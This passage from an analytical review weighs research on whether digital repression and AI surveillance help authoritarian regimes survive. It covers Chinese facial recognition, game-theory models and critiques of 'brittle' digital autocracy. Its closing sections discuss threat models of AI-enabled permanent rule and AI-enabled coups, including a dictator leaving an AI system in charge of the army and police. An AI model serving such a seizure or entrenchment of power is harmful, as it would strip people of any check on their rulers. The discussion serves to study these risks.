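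That doesn't explain Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's 2023 chapter in Ogden and Hagen's collection, where they write that "digital repression is making authoritarian regimes more durable" and cite the working paper. This is a causal claim, which the working paper doesn't support. They also repeat the comparison of survivors with the 37 regimes that fell, again without the adjusted results. A reader who knew only the essay and the chapter would wrongly think that the three had settled the question.

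### Later research

The most relevant newer result is about leaders rather than regimes. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that autocrats were more likely to stay in power where their governments used online disinformation more actively. Yoo and Moon argue that disinformation helps a leader justify purges of rival elites, and silences those rivals or deters them from organizing. Neither the working paper's index nor its protest test captures this mechanism.

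But regimes often outlast their leaders. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime. Disinformation could therefore protect a dictator from his colleagues without much affecting how long the regime lasts. A leader who already controls his colleagues may also find it easier to run a disinformation campaign, so causation could again run in either direction.

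*How Authoritarianism Transforms* lists both the essay and the working paper among studies of how technology affects regime duration and protest, and argues that this field lacks the theory needed to connect its findings to rulers' aims. It treats digitization as an intervening variable, a step between a ruler's wish to keep power and the outcome, rather than as an independent cause.

This is largely a theoretical version of the confounding problem in the survival tests. Rulers choose how much to repress online, and their reasons may affect how long they last. The tools may still have an effect, since a step in the middle of a causal chain can change the outcome. The same article also suggests that digital surveillance could weaken a regime by shifting influence from older security chiefs to a new group of technical experts, whose loyalty the ruler then has to worry about.

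Feldstein's index would allow a better test. It covers 2005 to 2024, seven years beyond the working paper's sample, and includes a separate index of digital capacity built from the same four ratings. It adds ratings of disinformation by governments and parties and of arrests for political posts, and drops the rating of state-controlled platforms. Feldstein published the data in November 2025 but did not test regime survival. A new test would still depend on the same project's expert ratings, and the seven extra years would add only about 14 collapses if regimes collapsed at the earlier rate.

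### Regimes that fell after 2017

Some of those later collapses were in countries with a great deal of digital repression. Sudan's regime ranks 11th, Bangladesh's 14th and Syria's 19th among the 89 in the working paper's chart. Sudan's government blocked social media during the protests that began in December 2018, and the army removed Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet across Bangladesh in July 2024, and she fled the country in August. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024. Censorship does little to stop an armed offensive, and Assad's main foreign backers, Russia and Iran, didn't rescue him.

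Venezuela, which ranks 27th, lost its leader in January 2026, when American forces captured Nicolás Maduro and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Because a foreign power removed him, the case is not evidence either way on whether digital repression protects a regime from its own people.

Of the 20 highest-scoring regimes in the chart, 17 were still in power at the end of 2017, and 14 of those survived to the end of 2024, including North Korea's, China's and Saudi Arabia's. At the average risk of 3.7 percent a year, about four of the 17 would have fallen in that time. At the lower risk of 2.4 percent, two or three would have. Three fell, which is consistent with either rate.

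About three of the 17 lowest-scoring regimes still in power at the end of 2017 had also fallen by the end of 2024. Armenia's and Malaysia's fell in 2018, and Botswana's ruling party lost an election in 2024 after 58 years in power. Thailand's is arguably a fourth, since the leader of its 2014 coup left office after the 2023 election. This rough count doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups, but it shows that a few more years of collapses can tell us little about an effect of this size.

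## What does this imply about AI and the concentration of power?

The 2020 research offers little direct evidence about AI, because the working paper's data end in 2017 and none of the six ratings in its index of digital repression measures AI. Later studies suggest that AI helps a government prevent unrest, at least in China. But a small group would need to do much more than prevent unrest to rule permanently, and the essay and the working paper cover only part of what it would need to do.

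The rating closest to AI measures how comprehensively a government monitors political content on social media. A government that pays thousands of people to read posts could score as high as one that uses software. In the essay, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues still call AI surveillance "the most significant evolution in digital authoritarianism," based on the mechanisms they describe and on examples, mostly from China. The claim was also partly a forecast. In the working paper, Frantz and colleagues concede that digital autocracies may not yet be able to use all the data they collect, and predict that better analysis will help.

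### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on AI itself comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They compared Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, to see whether police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether it then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted by software from news reports. From nearly three million government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019, they identified 28,023 in which security agencies hired facial recognition firms.

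Security agencies bought more of the technology after unrest, and most of the increase came in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Something else, such as a local economic shock, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Weather affects whether people gather but has no obvious link to police budgets, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather predicted and found similar results.

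Testing whether facial recognition reduces unrest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in each prefecture when the weather favored it. The rise was smaller where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to some prefectures being richer or more modern.

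This research deals with cause and effect better than the working paper's protest test, but it covers milder unrest. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests. Almost half were threats, such as to boycott something, and the rest were demands. Local unrest of this kind rarely endangers the Communist Party, and the economists say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

The data also come from news reports, so the benefit would look too large if better surveillance helped officials suppress those reports. Beraja and colleagues answer that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, are very similar.

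Their other main finding is that repression helped the AI industry. Two years after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. This somewhat supports the essay's forecast that Chinese methods will spread, although the exports weren't necessarily surveillance tools.

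Recent research outside China is less able to measure effects. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including license plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and China's policing platform in Xinjiang. They found that the same features enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly. Police used data that the state had collected for other purposes, the rules did little to deter misuse, and the people meant to check the software's output often failed to do so.

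Sania and colleagues chose systems that fitted a list of worrying uses, so their comparison can't show how often AI leads to repression or whether it keeps governments in power. But it makes the essay's warning about fragile democracies more concrete.

### When prevention beats protest

Protesters can use new technology too, so its overall effect depends on how each side responds to the other. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people will do.

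In their model, a government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, which means surveillance, censorship and other ways of stopping an opposition before it can organize. At the same time, an opposition group decides how much effort to put into mobilizing people. Effort is costly for both, and better technology makes it cheaper for both. The regime falls only if prevention fails and mobilization then succeeds:

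chance of downfall = (1 − chance that prevention works) × chance that mobilization succeeds

The government represses more when it expects the opposition to try harder, because it has more to lose from doing nothing. Expecting more repression discourages the opposition, whose work is then more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore encourages the government to increase preventive repression, both because repression becomes easier and because the opposition is better equipped. The opposition faces conflicting incentives, since organizing becomes easier but also more likely to fail.

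Dragu and Lupu work through a simple example in which each side's chance of success equals its effort, and its cost is the effort squared divided by 2t, where t is the level of technology. The solution is:

chance that prevention works = t² / (1 + t²)

chance that mobilization succeeds = t / (1 + t²)

chance of downfall = t / (1 + t²)²

The table gives the results for several levels of technology. The numbers illustrate the logic and don't estimate the risk in any real country.

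| Technology (t) | Prevention works | Mobilization succeeds if prevention fails | Regime falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

The danger to the regime rises at first, peaks when t is about 0.58, and then falls. Dragu and Lupu describe the peak as the point after which the opposition cuts back its effort, but in their example the opposition keeps increasing its effort until t reaches 1. Between 0.58 and 1, the regime becomes safer even though its opponents are trying harder, because prevention is improving faster than mobilization.

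The model could explain why social media helped bring down dictators in 2011 and why later technology might protect them. In the model, better technology always increases prevention but can raise or lower the risk of downfall, which may be one reason the working paper's protest result is clearer than its survival result. Because t has no real-world unit, nobody can measure which side of the peak a country is on.

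A technology that helps only the government makes the regime safer at every level. Dragu and Lupu suggest that facial recognition may be an example, since opposition groups have little use for it. A ruler who can choose which technologies to admit will favor this kind and block those that mainly help protesters. General-purpose AI is harder to classify because the police can use a language model to sift through messages, while activists can use the same model to write and translate appeals.

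The model leaves out the generals and ministers who might turn on the ruler, and it assumes that repression never makes anyone angrier. If surveillance creates new opponents, extra prevention could help the ruler less than the example implies, or even backfire.

In a shorter article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu point to Egypt, where no movement like the one of 2011 has reappeared, and to China, where most protests are small and local. Egypt is a weak example because its security forces also killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, which would deter people even without surveillance. China is a better example, but even there protests against covid lockdowns broke out in several cities in November 2022.

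### The case that AI makes dictatorships brittle

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use those protests to argue that AI can't give rulers reliable control over a whole population. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the regime. If it is high, the police miss real opponents.

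False alarms are a severe problem because active dissidents are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat and the system is right 99 percent of the time. In a population of one million, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic is right, but they go too far in writing that no amount of processing power can change it. If better software cut the error rate for innocent people from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, false alarms would drop from about 10,000 to 100. AI that could investigate each alarm would also shorten the backlog that they argue human checking creates. And some rulers accept mistakes on an enormous scale. China's mass detention of Uighurs, for example, has not visibly weakened the Communist Party's hold on power.

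Their argument about bad data is harder to answer with better software. People who know what a surveillance system flags will switch to coded language or leave their phones at home. Local officials hide or exaggerate trouble, depending on what their superiors want to hear. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's covid health codes red to stop them traveling to protest about frozen bank deposits. The software did what the officials wanted, but the codes were no longer a reliable guide to who was a health risk.

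In *Strong Yet Brittle*, Mansted (2020) cites the essay as an example of the view that digital tools make autocracies durable. She argues that rulers adopt these tools mainly because they feel insecure. The Chinese purchases fit her argument because they followed unrest.

Mansted lists eight weaknesses of digital authoritarianism, of which the most serious may be poor information. In Wuhan, officials suppressed early reports of the coronavirus and punished doctors who raised the alarm, so China's leaders lost time despite their surveillance. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace extended this argument in Foreign Affairs in 2022, writing that AI trained on distorted data can reinforce a dictator's mistaken beliefs.

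Two of Mansted's other points are weaker. Her example of an AI system that could "fail hard" is a collapse of China's social credit records, but China has no single national score on which everything depends. She also expects state control to hamper innovation, whereas Beraja and colleagues found that security contracts led firms to produce more commercial software. However, Beraja and colleagues counted new products, and Mansted worries mainly about basic research.

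None of these critics predicts how often regimes will collapse, but their arguments imply different patterns:

- If Anastasopoulos and Lian are right, long quiet periods should end in large protests that surprise the ruler, followed by abrupt changes of policy.
- If Mansted is right, digital autocracies should be most likely to fall in economic or political crises, when they can't win support by governing well and depend most on controlling information.
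- If Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right, the danger should come from policy disasters and badly judged wars, which may weaken a regime years later.

Someone who thinks digital tools make regimes durable can accept much of this. Dictators received bad information from informants and frightened officials long before AI, so the critics need to show that AI makes the problem worse. A regime can also fail to prevent an uprising and still survive it. After protests against its covid restrictions, China's government dropped most of the restrictions in December 2022, punished some of the protesters and stayed in power.

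In Iran, the harshest example, the government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 protests spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. The cameras didn't prevent the protests, and the regime needed people willing to shoot protesters.

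### From lasting longer to permanent rule

Some people worry that AI could let a dictatorship last for thousands of years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that totalitarian regimes have fallen because of foreign enemies, resistance at home or trouble over succession, and that advanced AI might remove all three. The article doesn't cite Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright.

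80,000 Hours puts the risk of permanent rule at about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 percent chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone tries to establish it, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. All three numbers are guesses, and raising the last one to 20 percent would quadruple the estimate.

The 2020 research is mainly about domestic resistance. Using it in an argument about permanent rule requires several further claims.

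Kendall-Taylor and colleagues discuss monitoring insiders, but their evidence is complaints on Weibo, which is weak evidence that AI can control the elite. A general planning a coup is unlikely to appear in complaints about a corrupt mayor. Whoever runs the surveillance system also becomes a potential threat, because that person can watch the ruler's allies and perhaps the ruler.

AI would also have to replace the people a ruler depends on. There is now some evidence for the essay's point that software needs fewer staff than the Stasi did. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies with more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and that more of those they did hire had skilled desk jobs. But the police still needed people, and surveillance is only part of their work. Someone has to make arrests and, in a crisis, fire on crowds. Soldiers sometimes refuse, and 80,000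 Hours warns that autonomous weapons would remove that check. The 2020 research covers surveillance and censorship but not weapons.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this concern in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research group. They argue that AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power, including in a democracy, without the broad cooperation that coups have needed until now. The essay is about a different danger, from rulers who already have power. The two dangers could even have opposite effects on how long regimes last. When a coup replaces one ruling group with another, the regime data count it as a collapse, so AI could make regimes less durable while concentrating power in fewer hands.

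Succession is a further obstacle, and the 2020 research doesn't examine how technology affects it. Some regimes already outlive their leaders, as North Korea's has twice, but a new leader can change course. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and police with instructions to pursue the same goals forever. The system would have to keep following those instructions for centuries, in situations the dictator never imagined, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

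Finally, the regime would have to withstand foreign rivals. The working paper's survival tests don't measure this, because they exclude collapses caused by foreign armies. 80,000 Hours argues that a state with much better AI than its rivals might dominate them. That would depend on the balance of power between states, and buying Chinese cameras doesn't give Uganda's government such an advantage.

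Even if digital repression makes collapse less likely, the reduction is far too small to make a regime permanent. At the average risk of 3.7 percent a year, a dictatorship has about a 2 percent chance of lasting another century. At the average risk of 2.4 percent implied by the pooled estimate, the chance is about 9 percent. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a dictatorship would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent, less than a fiftieth of the average. The working paper's 17 years of data are not enough to establish whether AI could lower the risk that far, or keep it there through wars, depressions and changes of leader.

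A durable regime doesn't necessarily concentrate power. In the survival tests, dictatorships with an established party were less likely to fall, and such regimes usually share power among more people than one-man dictatorships do. Rulers have shared power partly because they needed other people to govern and fight for them. If AI removed that need, a ruler might be able to stay in power for a long time without sharing it.
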